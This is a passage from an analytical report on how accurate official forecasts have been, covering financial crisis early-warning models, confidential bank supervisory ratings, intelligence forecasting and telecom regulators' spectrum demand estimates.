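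Rose and Spiegel could not link most of the commonly cited causes of the 2008 crisis to the damage countries suffered. A forecaster in 2006 would have had a harder task, not knowing that a crisis was coming or which causes people would later cite. Rose and Spiegel therefore doubted that early-warning systems could work. They left out contagion between countries, so their result does not rule out a model based on who had lent to whom. Their update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, again found few reliable indicators, though richer countries seemed to have suffered more.

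Other economists got better results. *Assessing Systemic Risks and Predicting Systemic Events* (Lo Duca and Peltonen, 2010) reports that a model combining domestic and global weaknesses did well at predicting the 2007–08 crisis from earlier data. Beutel (2018) found that standard statistical models would have predicted it for many countries, mainly from credit booms, rising asset prices and external imbalances, and that more elaborate machine learning methods added little.

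These findings conflict less than they seem to. Beutel's models predict whether a country will have a banking crisis, while Rose and Spiegel tried to explain how much its economy suffered, and a country can suffer badly from a crisis that began elsewhere. There is also reason to discount the successes, because researchers who built models after 2008 already knew that credit and house prices were worth including, even if they kept the later data out of their calculations. The IMF's evaluators made the same point about the Vulnerability Exercise for advanced economies, which the IMF started only in 2009. With the data available in 2006, it would have picked out the United States, Britain and Iceland, but its designers already knew which countries had got into trouble.

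The IMF now uses a suite of models. *A Model to Assess the Probabilities of Growth, Fiscal, and Financial Crises* (Basu, Chamon and Crowe, 2017) describes separate models for each type of crisis, and for advanced and emerging economies. Their most important test will be how they perform in a crisis that their builders did not have in mind.

### The Bank of England evaluates its own scanning

In December 2023 the Bank of England's board asked its Independent Evaluation Office whether the Bank used horizon scanning effectively. The office published its *IEO evaluation of horizon scanning* in June 2025. Its evaluators spoke to more than 75 staff and 21 outside organisations, ran two surveys, sat in on meetings and examined how the Bank had scanned for developments in AI and geopolitics over ten years.

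They separated routine risk monitoring from scanning, which they defined as dealing with fundamental changes, often from outside economics, that could reshape the Bank's task. By this definition, most of the pre-2008 warnings were closer to routine monitoring.

The evaluators found plenty of activity but little coordination. Each part of the Bank decided whether and how to scan, and they shared no common definition of it. Most teams that set a time frame looked two to five years ahead, though time frames ranged from one year to a hundred. Staff did not always know of colleagues' work, and reports were spread across internal folders and websites. Scanning influenced policy far more than it influenced the Bank's plans for staff and skills.

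The AI case study followed the same pattern. The evaluators found a rich range of work on AI and thought the Bank could connect it better and remove obstacles to sharing it. They did not report when the Bank first noticed any particular development in AI or what it expected to come of it.

The evaluators deliberately looked at structures and processes "rather than evaluating any specific analytical judgements made". Their own definition of scanning begins with identifying early signals of significant trends, and dated documents can show whether a team did that, although many of the outside practitioners they interviewed stressed that scenarios are not predictions. The evaluators had ten years of documents on AI, which gave them an unusually good opportunity to measure lead time, but they did not use it.

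The evaluators' nine recommendations are organisational. They include a shared definition, closer contact with outside experts, more time for committees to discuss the results, and perhaps a small central team and a senior champion, much as the British government's review had proposed for Whitehall in 2012. A single store for all scanning work, old and new, may be the most useful for accuracy. The evaluators wanted it so that staff could find one another's reports, but it would also let a later evaluator see what the Bank had flagged, and when.

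### Talking to firms about new products

Statistical models need historical data, which new products lack, so financial regulators have set up their own ways of talking with firms early. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over much of the FSA's work, opened an Innovation Hub in 2014 to give new firms informal guidance. In 2016 it added a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test products on a limited number of real customers. Each firm agrees safeguards with an FCA case officer beforehand, runs the test for some months and then reports the results.

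The FCA learned useful things from the sandbox about the obstacles that innovators face. Its review of the first year noted that banks were refusing accounts to some of the firms, and that small start-ups struggled to find customers for their tests. The review's headline figures were also about the firms. About 90% of those that completed a test in the first group went on towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after the test.

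Independent economists measured much the same thing with better methods. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that had not entered, and were 50% more likely to raise any. A later version also found that they survived longer. These are reasonable tests of a policy that aims to encourage innovation, but they don't show whether the FCA anticipated new products or risks earlier than it would have by reading the trade press. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

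The FCA has since extended the idea to AI with a scheme called AI Live Testing, in which financial firms try out AI systems under supervision. A second group of firms has joined, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. The same article describes a March 2026 foresight paper on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human help. The FCA and three other British regulators wrote the paper, drawing on workshops and a public call for views. They described four scenarios, which differ in how capable agents become and how widely people use them. They ranked widespread use of agents that are not very capable as the most acute near-term risk. In a few years someone could check whether that ranking was right.

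### Ten meetings with FTX

A firm can also talk to a regulator often without giving it any warning. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran from the Bahamas, owned a small American derivatives business regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It applied for the CFTC's permission to let that business's customers trade with borrowed money without going through a broker. The CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, told the Senate in December 2022 that the agency had met Bankman-Fried and his team ten times in fourteen months about the application.

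By then FTX was bankrupt. Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars belonging to customers of the offshore exchange and passed the money to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The first public sign of serious trouble came nine days before the bankruptcy, when the news site CoinDesk described a leaked Alameda balance sheet.

FTX had asked for the meetings and chosen their subject, and they dealt with the wrong part of the group. The American business was solvent and its customers' money was intact, so the CFTC would have learned nothing about the fraud even from a perfect review of the application. The CFTC had no authority over the offshore exchange and could not demand its accounts.

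This is only one case, and fraud is especially hard to learn about from the person committing it. An honest firm has less to hide, but a regulator faces a milder form of the same problem whenever a firm sets the agenda. The regulator hears about the product the firm wants approved and has to find out about everything else by other means. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because they can demand a bank's records.

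## Whether inside information improves official forecasts: evidence from banking and intelligence

Bank examiners read loan files, question managers and inspect internal reports that investors never see. They grade each bank on what they find, and American regulators have kept those grades for decades. Researchers can therefore check whether adding the grades to public information would have improved forecasts. This is the best-measured test of whether inside information helps forecasters. The evidence from intelligence agencies, whose analysts see classified material, is much thinner.

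### The rating and the public baseline

The grade is a supervisory rating called CAMELS, after the six things examiners assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners added the last one in 1997, so older studies call the rating CAMEL. Each part, and the bank as a whole, gets a grade from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) reports that 89% of quarterly observations between 2000 and 2023 were a 1 or a 2, and only 3% were a 4 or a 5.

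Regulators keep the ratings confidential, because news that examiners expect a bank to fail could cause it to fail. Only supervisors and a bank's senior managers learn its rating, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) once withheld it even from the managers.

A rating mixes facts that anyone could find in the bank's published accounts, facts that examiners found inside the bank, and the examiners' own judgement. A bank with a 5 usually has dreadful published accounts as well, so it proves little that poor ratings come before trouble. The rating has to add something to the public baseline, the best forecast that public information allows. The usual way to test this is a regression:

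$$\text{outcome}=a+b\times\text{public forecast}+c\times\text{rating}+\text{error}$$

*c* will be close to zero unless the rating contains useful information that the public forecast doesn't already reflect.

### What ratings would have added to economic forecasts

Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1998), in *Does the Federal Reserve Have an Informational Advantage?*, applied this test to the whole American economy. As their public baseline, they used forecasts from Data Resources, Georgia State University and the University of Michigan, three leading commercial forecasters. In the middle of each quarter, the forecasters predicted unemployment and consumer price inflation for that quarter and the next three. The data run from 1978 to mid-1996, though Georgia State's forecasts begin in 1980.

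The study's only measure of inside information was the share of all bank assets held by banks with a rating of 5 in the month before each forecast. This share averaged about 1% and reached roughly 2.5% in the worst periods. A high share could warn of trouble because bad loans might be the first sign that borrowers across the economy are struggling, or because weak banks might themselves do damage by lending less. The study did not try to separate these two explanations.

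The table gives the average gap between the actual figure and the forecast for each extra percentage point in that share, allowing for the size of the forecast.

| Quarter being forecast | Unemployment (percentage points) | Inflation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Current | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Next | +0.18 | −0.47 |
| Third | +0.24 | −0.93 |
| Fourth | +0.26 | −1.00 |

When more of the banking system was in trouble, unemployment turned out higher and inflation lower than the forecasters expected. These errors were larger for forecasts further ahead. All four unemployment results were statistically significant, as were the inflation results for three and four quarters ahead.

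Peek, Rosengren and Tootell give an example in *Using Bank Supervisory Data to Improve Macroeconomic Forecasts*. Suppose every private forecaster expects unemployment to stay at 5.5% for a year, while banks rated 5 hold 2.5% of assets. They calculate that adding the ratings would raise the unemployment forecast for the fourth quarter by almost half a percentage point. A central bank might well change interest rates over a difference of that size.

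The gain in an ordinary quarter would have been much smaller. A one-standard-deviation change (0.84 points) in the share of assets at the worst banks shifted the fourth-quarter unemployment forecast by about a quarter of a point, while the forecasts typically missed by 0.7 points. This implies that the ratings would have explained about a tenth of the variance in the errors and reduced the typical miss by only about 5%, from 0.70 to 0.66 or 0.67 points. The figures for inflation imply a similar gain. Peek and colleagues call the advantage substantial, which describes the bad years better than the average year.

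The pattern was similar for all three forecasters and for the average of a larger panel of 50, so it did not come from one poor forecaster. It also did not depend only on the banking troubles around 1990. Without the quarters from spring 1988 to autumn 1991, the inflation results became stronger, and the unemployment results held for the current and next quarters but not for the later two.

The most important check was whether published bank accounts could have replaced the confidential ratings. *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?* (Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, 1999) added five public measures of the banks' health, such as capital, bad loans and profits. Only one of the 40 estimated effects was significant, which suggests that forecasters had already used these measures. The confidential ratings still helped to predict unemployment in all four quarters, but inflation only in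 the fourth.

This is good evidence that examiners knew something the forecasters did not, but weaker evidence of how much their knowledge would have improved forecasts made at the time. Peek and colleagues estimated the link between ratings and forecast errors from the whole period, whereas a forecaster in 1985 would have had to estimate its size from a few years of data. The study also covered only 74 quarters, with a handful of banking downturns, and the three forecasters tended to make the same mistakes at the same time, so their forecasts were not three independent tests. Two of the three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston while Congress was considering bills to take bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, so the finding was convenient for their employer, though that does not make it wrong.

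### The staff who did not have the ratings

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, held the ratings throughout, but the 1999 paper found that its own economists' forecasts left out as much of the information in the ratings as the private forecasts did.

The explanation is that most of the economists who prepared the forecasts were not allowed to see the ratings. The Federal Reserve shared them on a need-to-know basis with examiners, governors and the presidents of its regional banks. Sharing the ratings with a large team of forecasters would have risked leaks.

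The governors and presidents did have access to the inside information, and it seems to have influenced them. Peek and colleagues examined the interest-rate committee's votes from 1968 to 1994, allowing for the staff's forecasts. If the share of assets at banks rated 5 rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, with everything else at its average, the chance that a member would vote to raise rates fell from nearly 40% to under 10%, and the chance of a vote to cut them rose from under 5% to 23%. These shifts were in the right direction, given how the forecasts tended to err. Members may also have been reacting to the state of the banks for other reasons, such as wanting to protect them.

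The ratings also needed interpretation. Peek and colleagues suspected that examiners hesitated to give the largest banks a 5, so they tested whether a 4 at one of the 50 largest banks carried similar information. It did in the inflation forecasts. A forecaster who saw only the ratings, without knowing where examiners had been lenient, would have missed part of the warning. This supports keeping forecasters close to examiners, though Peek and colleagues describe their evidence on this point as only suggestive.

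### How quickly the advantage fades

A rating describes a bank on the day of the examination, so it becomes less useful for forecasting as the bank changes. This information decay mattered a great deal in the late 1980s, when many American banks went several years between full examinations while others were failing in large numbers.

In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, Cole and Gunther (1995) measured how the accuracy of CAMEL ratings decays by testing how well they predicted bank failures. Their public baseline was a statistical model that used seven figures from banks' quarterly accounts: equity, long-overdue loans, loans no longer earning interest, foreclosed property, net income, investment securities and large deposits.

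1. They fitted the model to accounts from the end of 1985 and to failures between April 1986 and March 1988.
2. They fed it the accounts from the end of 1987, to get each bank's chance of failing between April 1988 and March 1990.
3. They ranked the same banks by their latest confidential rating, using the average of the component grades to order banks with the same overall grade.
4. They compared both rankings with the failures that followed: 244 among 9,880 banks.

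The confidential ratings were more accurate than the model only when they were at most two quarters old. Ratings of all ages taken together were clearly less accurate than the model. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, reached the same conclusion and found that accuracy began to decline noticeably in the second or third quarter after the rating.

Cole and Gunther acknowledged that the test was hard on ratings. Examiners do not design ratings to predict failure, and with only five grades, thousands of banks share the same rating. Regulators also try to rescue the banks they rate 5, and successful rescues make the ratings look less accurate. The model itself depends partly on inspection, because examiners check the accounts it uses. It also needs roughly 50 to 100 failures to learn from, and the United States had only 11 in 1994.

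Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, studied how long an old rating helps to predict the next one. Using 49,455 full examinations from 1989 to 1995, they compared a model based only on banks' accounts and other background facts with one that added the previous rating. They fitted both models to one year's examinations and used them to forecast the next year's ratings.

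Each model gave a probability for each of the five grades. Hirtle and Lopez scored it on the probability it had given to the grade that the examiners then chose:

$$\text{score}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_n(\text{actual grade of bank }n)$$

A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives a bank a 30% chance of a 2, a 50% chance of a 3 and a 20% chance of a 4. It scores 0.69 for that bank if the examiners choose a 3 and 1.61 if they choose a 4.

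Including a bank's previous rating improved forecasts of its new one for one and a half to three years after the previous rating was given. In 1990, for banks whose last rating was up to a year and a half old, the model with the rating got 75% of the new ratings right, against 67% for the model without it. For banks with older ratings, both models got about 40% right. Including a rating more than three years old usually made the forecast worse.

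For banks last rated 3, 4 or 5, the information stayed useful for only three to six quarters. Troubled banks change faster than healthy ones, so the information went out of date soonest at the banks supervisors most needed to understand. It also went out of date faster across the industry during the banking troubles at the start of the period.

The two studies differ on how long a rating stays useful, with one finding two quarters and the other up to twelve, mostly because they asked different questions. Cole and Gunther asked whether the rating or the model did better alone, while Hirtle and Lopez asked whether the rating added anything to a model. An old rating can be worse than fresh accounts and still improve a forecast that already uses them. Examiners also know a bank's last rating when they choose the new one, and if they are slow to change their minds, the old rating will predict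 the new one without revealing much about the bank. Hirtle and Lopez themselves treat twelve quarters as an upper bound. They judged the yearly examinations that Congress had required since 1991 to be reasonable, especially for weak banks.

### One year ahead and five years ahead

Even a fresh rating helps only with the near future. Correia and colleagues had the confidential records of all commercial bank examinations in the United States from 2000 to 2023, and compared ratings with published accounts as predictors of about 550 failures. They used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen failing bank as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results when the researchers fitted each method only to earlier data:

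| When the bank failed | Rating alone | Published accounts alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

The rating predicted failures within a year slightly better than the accounts did, but it was clearly worse at predicting later failures. The age of the ratings does not explain this, because Correia and colleagues found similar differences looking only at dates when examiners had just finished their work.

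The likely reason is that examiners judged a bank's present condition well but gave too little weight to how fast it had grown. Banks that expand their lending very fast are more likely to fail several years later. Examiners gave such banks only slightly worse ratings, and during the credit boom of 2000 to 2007 the share of banks they rated 3 or worse stayed historically low. They may have shared the general optimism, and may also have found it hard to criticise a profitable, growing bank for a problem that had not yet appeared.

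In an average quarter, only 0.29% of banks were within a year of failing, so even very accurate one-year forecasts would have flagged mostly banks that survived. A supervisor using the ratings could have caught close to 90% of the failures while wrongly flagging about 5% of the other banks, but only about one flagged bank in twenty would have failed within the year. A stricter threshold would have caught 75% of the failures while wrongly flagging under 1% of the other banks, and at least 18% of the flagged banks would have failed within the year.

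At such low base rates, combining the two kinds of information helped more than the AUC suggests. Correia and colleagues also set each method's threshold so high that it caught only a tenth of the coming failures. Of the banks flagged, 28% failed within a year when the method used ratings alone, 30% when it used accounts alone, and 50% when it used both.

However, comparing ratings with public accounts doesn't fully separate inside from outside information. A bank usually closes because its supervisors decide to close it, so a rating of 5 partly reflects their intentions. This makes the ratings look more predictive in the final year than they are. Examiners also improve the accounts by making banks correct them. In a quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards. If examinations stopped, forecasts based on the public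 accounts would probably get worse too.

### What examiners add to the numbers

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tried to isolate the examiners' own contribution. It covered 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 2005 and 2023. Holding companies have their own confidential rating, also from 1 to 5. A benchmark that predicted each rating from financial figures and, where shares were traded, market data explained 70 to 80% of the variation.

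Some of the 70 to 80% that the benchmark explains reflects older inside information rather than public knowledge, because the benchmark includes the company's previous rating, which is confidential and is its strongest predictor. Published figures beyond a handful of basic ratios added little. For companies with traded shares, going from 6 variables to 34 raised the share explained only from 68% to 71%.

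The remaining 20 to 30% could reflect new information, an examiner's temperament or error. Beyhaghi and colleagues reasoned that if examiners were adding information, their ratings should differ more from the benchmark when they could learn more. The average difference was 0.22 of a grade. It was 0.027 larger when examiners worked on site, 0.042 larger when the company was not publicly traded, and 0.033 smaller when the examiners' office was more than 50 miles away. This pattern is consistent with examiners learning more when they have better access, but the effects are modest, at roughly 12 to 20% of the average difference.

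Ratings also depended on the examiner. Examiners who rated other companies one grade more harshly than the benchmark rated the next one about a quarter of a grade more harshly. Leniency varied over time too. During the financial crisis, ratings were on average 0.28 of a grade more generous than predicted. They were slightly harsh by 2014 and lenient again in the years before the bank failures of 2023.

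An examiner's rating can differ from the benchmark and still be wrong. For each grade by which a rating was unexpectedly harsh, the company had 5.9% fewer assets a year later, and it held more capital. The rating changed the company's behaviour, so we can't tell from these results whether the examiner had foreseen trouble. Unexpectedly generous ratings are better evidence. If examiners had been generous because they knew something good about the company, bad loans should have fallen or stayed the same. Instead they rose by about 0.1% of assets, against an average of 1.3%, so on average the generosity was a mistake or encouraged risk.

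CAMELS ratings may soon depend less on judgement and more on published figures. In May 2026, the council of American bank regulators proposed the first changes to the system in thirty years, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Federal agencies propose revisions to CAMELS rating system* (2026). To make ratings more transparent and predictable, the proposal would reduce the special weight of the management grade and concentrate on measurable financial risks. Ratings that banks can predict more easily are also easier for outsiders to predict, so the change could reduce the inside information in the ratings.

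### Silicon Valley Bank: knowing and acting

Examiners can have the right information and still fail to prevent a collapse. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it was rated 2, or "satisfactory". Such cases are unusual. Correia and colleagues found that only 7% of ratings in the year before a failure were 1 or 2, while 70% were 5.

The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. Its published accounts for the end of 2022 showed losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against equity of about $16 billion. Most of its deposits were above the FDIC insurance limit. On 9 March, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

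The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough about the problems they did see. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners identified weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they issued a formal finding only in November 2022. They were planning to lower the relevant rating when the bank collapsed.

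A study that scored only the rating would count Silicon Valley Bank as a miss, but someone who read the examiners' files would call it a partial hit followed by a slow response. The bank's bond losses were public, which also weakens any claim that the problem was a lack of inside information.

Correia and colleagues used a natural experiment to measure the value of supervisory action. Many smaller banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. The timetable largely determined which was in charge early in the 2008 crisis. Banks under the stricter supervisor were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, compared with an overall failure rate of 3.4%. Those that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less. The stricter supervisors mainly forced banks to admit losses that other supervisors tolerated,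 which also reduced lending.

### Classified material against open sources

Intelligence agencies provide a second comparison between people with secret information and people without it. Between 2011 and 2015, the research agency of the American intelligence community paid several university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Members of the public answered questions such as whether a given leader would leave office by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them, and gave extra weight to forecasts from those with the best records. It called its best forecasters "superforecasters".

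The project is famous for the claim that these amateurs beat professional analysts who could read classified reports. The usual figure, 30%, comes from a 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, which did not give the underlying data. This anecdote about an unpublished comparison doesn't show whether the two groups answered the same questions on the same days or whether researchers combined their answers in the same way.

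Goldstein and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using the intelligence community's own prediction market, where staff with security clearance traded on the same kind of question. The Good Judgment Project's best method, which pooled its volunteers' individual forecasts with a weighting formula, was clearly more accurate than the classified market. But a prediction market made up of the project's volunteers performed only about as well as the classified one.

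So most of the amateurs' lead came from the way the project combined its forecasts, and the claim that they beat the professionals is too strong. Still, staff with access to secrets, forecasting through a prediction market, did no better in a like-for-like contest, which casts some doubt on the value of secrets. There are several possible reasons for this result. The questions had to make sense to the public, which probably excluded those on which secret material helps most. Analysts took part alongside their normal work, and a market with few active traders responds slowly to what any one of them knows. Some analysts may never have looked up the relevant reports. The study therefore cannot show how much a classified report would have helped someone who had read it.

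Peek and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of inside information, because they added the secret number to the public forecast. An equivalent test in intelligence would have the same people forecast before and after reading the classified file, and compare both forecasts with the outcome.

The British government could use Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting platform launched in 2020, to test whether inside information improves forecasts. Officials from across government use it to put probabilities on questions about international events and see how accurate they were. More than a thousand people used it in its first year. Its users range from intelligence analysts to officials in ordinary departments, so some have far more access to secret material than others. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these groups' accuracy.

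## Telecom regulators' forecasts of demand and technology

Telecom regulators have to act on forecasts much earlier than bank examiners do. Mobile networks need radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry wireless signals, but broadcasters, satellite companies and armed forces already occupy most of the useful frequencies. Moving them and relicensing the frequencies has taken between six and 13 years in the United States, according to *Mobile Broadband* (2010), a Federal Communications Commission staff paper. Regulators therefore have to forecast mobile data use about a decade ahead. If the forecast is too low, networks become congested or operators pay for extra masts, and if it is too high, the regulator moves existing users unnecessarily.

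### How the ITU turned users into megahertz

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates spectrum use, made its best-known forecast before a 2007 conference where governments were to choose new mobile frequencies. About thirty governments and organisations replied to an initial worldwide questionnaire, and ITU's *World mobile telecommunication market forecast* (2005) compiled their answers for 2010, 2015 and 2020.

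The forecasts for 2020 varied widely. China expected each user to consume 166 megabytes of data per day, the European regulators' group CEPT expected 1.46 gigabytes, and South Korea's figures work out at 2.6 gigabytes. South Korea expected nearly half of this to come from education services and only about a sixth from films.

ITU's *Estimated spectrum bandwidth requirements* (2006) then converted the market forecast into spectrum.

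1. Sort the demand. Staff divided services into 20 categories, by data rate and tolerance of delay, and places into six environments, such as offices in dense cities.
2. Estimate the traffic. For each combination they took the number of users per square kilometre, how often each user starts a session, the data rate and the length of a session.
3. Share it out. They split the traffic between large cells, small cells and hot spots, and between older mobile networks, newer ones and Wi-Fi.
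4. Divide by efficiency, meaning how many bits per second a network can carry in each cell for every hertz of spectrum.
5. Combine the results into a total, allowing for the smallest block of spectrum that an operator can use.

Leaving out the sharing and the allowance for delays, the core of the calculation is

$$\text{spectrum}=\frac{\text{users per km}^2\times\text{sessions per second}\times\text{data rate}\times\text{duration}\times\text{cell area}}{\text{efficiency}}$$

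One of the ITU's inputs for 2010 shows how the calculation works. In dense-city offices, the higher forecast was for 110,602 people per square kilometre using interactive services of medium data rate. Each person started 2.19 sessions an hour, and a session lasted 32 seconds at 1.37 megabits per second. That comes to 2.95 gigabits per second per square kilometre. A large cell covering 0.1 square kilometres would have to carry 295 megabits per second and, at an efficiency of 1 bit per second per hertz, would need 295 megahertz (MHz). A small cell covering 0.07 square kilometres at an efficiency of 2 would need only 103 MHz, so the choice of cell alone changes the answer almost threefold.

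The ITU also had some choice over the inputs. The questionnaire had produced a range for each quantity, but the ITU needed single numbers. It set the number of users 5% of the way up the range for its lower forecast and 25% for its higher one, and set session frequency, data rate and duration 30% of the way up. Using the same percentage for every service kept the services in proportion. But the formula multiplies these quantities together, so a modest change in the percentages could have changed the total a lot.

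| Total spectrum needed (MHz) | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower forecast | 760 | 1,300 | 1,280 |
| Higher forecast | 840 | 1,300 | 1,720 |

These totals assume a single network. With five networks side by side, the 2020 range rose to between 2,000 and 2,500 MHz.

### Too little traffic, too much spectrum

In 2011 the ITU reviewed its earlier market forecast, which few of the bodies in earlier sections ever did. *Assessment of the global mobile broadband deployments and forecasts* (2011) found that actual traffic in 2010 was more than five times some of the 2005 estimates. Some operators were already carrying more traffic than certain forecasts had predicted for 2020. One forecast predicted that data traffic would equal voice traffic in 2015, but data had overtaken voice by 2009.

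The ITU attributed the error to smartphones, tablets and the habits that came with them, which it said nobody had foreseen. But the 2005 forecasters had expected "intelligent mobile terminals" and listed web browsing, video streaming and music among the likely uses. They misjudged how fast people would adopt them, as Stockholm's analysts later did with hepatitis C drugs. By 2010 smartphones were only 13% of the world's handsets but produced 78% of handset traffic.

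The spectrum estimate was too high, even though traffic far exceeded the forecast. The ITU had put the need in 2010 at 760 MHz or more, while the United States, one of the most advanced markets, had 547 MHz available for mobile services that year. The FCC expected this to be enough until 2013, according to Computerworld's *FCC projects 275MHz spectrum deficit by 2014*. The ITU itself had admitted in 2006 that its 2010 figure for existing types of network might seem high.

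The worked example above suggests where the excess came from. In it, each office user downloads 12 megabytes in one busy hour, in just one of the 20 categories. A typical smartphone in Western Europe in 2010 generated 73 megabytes a month, including Wi-Fi. Laptops with mobile data cards used far more, about 1.4 gigabytes a month in the FCC's figures, but no city had 110,000 of them per square kilometre. The global forecast underestimated total traffic, but the spectrum calculation concentrated too much of it in the busiest places.

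ITU staff redid the calculation in 2013 to account for newer technology and recent growth in traffic. The new range for 2020 was 1,340 to 1,960 MHz, according to the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), with the caution that real needs could be lower or higher. The ITU had raised its spectrum estimate by only 5% to 14%, even though its earlier traffic forecast had been wrong by a factor of five.

Critics attacked the new figures at once. *Spectrum demand projections*, from the spectrum policy news service PolicyTracker, describes research claiming that the demand behind them was at least 100 times too high, and discusses confirmation bias as a possible reason. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators who stood to gain from the estimate, answered that the figures reflect peak demand. Peak demand does matter, since a network must cope with its busiest hour in its busiest street, but the example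 from 2006 was already a busy-hour figure for a dense city, and it still looks far too high.

### The American shortage of 2014

The FCC used a simpler method. It started from the spectrum that American networks were using for data in 2009 and scaled it up:

$$\text{data spectrum in 2014}=\text{data spectrum in 2009}\times\frac{\text{growth in traffic}}{\text{growth in cell sites}\times\text{growth in efficiency}}$$

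It then added the spectrum used for voice, which it assumed would stay the same. For instance, if data traffic grows 35-fold while the number of sites increases by 40% and spectral efficiency doubles, data needs 12.5 times as much spectrum.

The FCC estimated traffic growth by averaging three industry forecasts, from the equipment maker Cisco and the research firms Coda and Yankee Group. The average put traffic at five times its 2009 level by 2011 and 35 times by 2014. Brookings (2016) records that the FCC therefore projected a need for 637 MHz of spectrum in 2013 and 822 MHz in 2014. Only 547 MHz was available, which left a projected shortfall of 275 MHz in 2014, and the FCC announced a ["looming spectrum crunch"](FCC (2010)) in a press release.

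The FCC's traffic forecast was very accurate. *Substantial Licensed Spectrum Deficit (2015-2019)* (2017), from the economics consultancy Brattle, applied the FCC's growth rate to Cisco's 2009 figure for North America and got 562 petabytes a month for 2014. Cisco's count for that year was 563. The closeness of the match was partly luck, and Cisco supplied both the outcome and one of the forecasts. Averaging the forecasts also helped, because analysts' predictions of growth over five years ranged from 25-fold to 50-fold, and relying on a single firm could have produced a large error.

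The predicted shortage is harder to judge. The FCC's *National Broadband Plan* set a target of 300 MHz of new mobile spectrum within five years, and the agency fell well short. Brattle's *More Than 350 MHz of Additional Licensed Spectrum Needed*, a summary of work for the mobile industry's trade association CTIA, recommended increasing supply by more than half, which implies that it then stood below about 700 MHz. By the FCC's calculations, the country was more than 100 MHz short. Yet the networks carried the predicted traffic. Operators built more sites, moved customers to 4G, which carries more data per hertz, and reused frequencies from older networks. They also bought spectrum from one another and steered phones towards Wi-Fi. AT&T stopped selling unlimited data plans to new smartphone customers in 2010, and Verizon followed in 2011.

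FCC staff had allowed for much of this. They treated spectrum and cell sites as substitutes, warned that the end of "all you can eat" pricing could change the traffic, and said they were not aiming for definitive numbers. Their "deficit" meant that operators would have to spend about $120 billion more without new spectrum. TV Technology's *FCC White Paper Factors Out Undeveloped Wireless Spectrum* quotes the paper's figure of $550,000 per site, at which $120 billion would buy about 218,000 sites, nearly as many as the 246,000 that existed. Unlike the traffic forecast, this claim is hard to check, because nobody can observe what operators would have spent with more spectrum.

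The staff also made choices that favoured their conclusion. They projected flat growth in cell sites, although building had picked up in 2009, and argued that this showed the value of new spectrum. Broadcasters, whose channels the FCC wanted to reclaim, objected that mobile companies were not using all the frequencies they already held. The broadband plan had recommended the 300 MHz months earlier, and the staff wrote their paper to "validate the need" for it. High Tech Forum's *The FCC's Spectrum Deficit Estimate* nevertheless describes the method as straightforward and pragmatic compared with the alternatives. That is fair, because anyone could follow the method and change an assumption.

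### When growth slowed

Forecasts of mobile traffic were again too low, and then far too high. In 2011 the ITU quoted an industry forecast of 127 exabytes for the whole of 2020 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). By the end of 2020 networks were carrying about 50 exabytes every month. In 2015 ITU experts published new estimates of 607 exabytes a month in 2025 and 5,016 in 2030. Actual traffic in 2025 was below 200 exabytes a month, so the forecast for that year was at least three times the actual figure.

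The 2015 estimates had assumed growth of nearly 60% a year between 2020 and 2025. World traffic almost doubled in 2018, but by early 2025 it was growing by only about a fifth a year. Video had driven the boom, but people can watch only so many hours and see only so sharp a picture on a phone. William Webb, a former head of research at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had argued in his 2016 book *The 5G Myth* that demand would level off. He used public information, and most of the industry disagreed with him.

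Ofcom now uses a range of demand forecasts. Its 2022 paper on future demand for mobile data set out low, medium and high growth paths to 2035 and assessed how far better technology, more sites and spectrum already due to become available would meet demand in each. Ofcom expected these measures to be largely enough until about 2030. Using a range makes a single number less likely to drive policy, but a wide enough range is hard to prove wrong.

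Measurement has improved as well. Ericsson (2026), the Swedish equipment maker, bases its forecasts on regular measurements in around 100 live networks. Its totals include home broadband delivered over mobile networks, so part of the growth it reports is traffic that used to run through cables. Scoring such a forecast requires checking that the definition hasn't changed since the forecast was made.

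### Picking technologies

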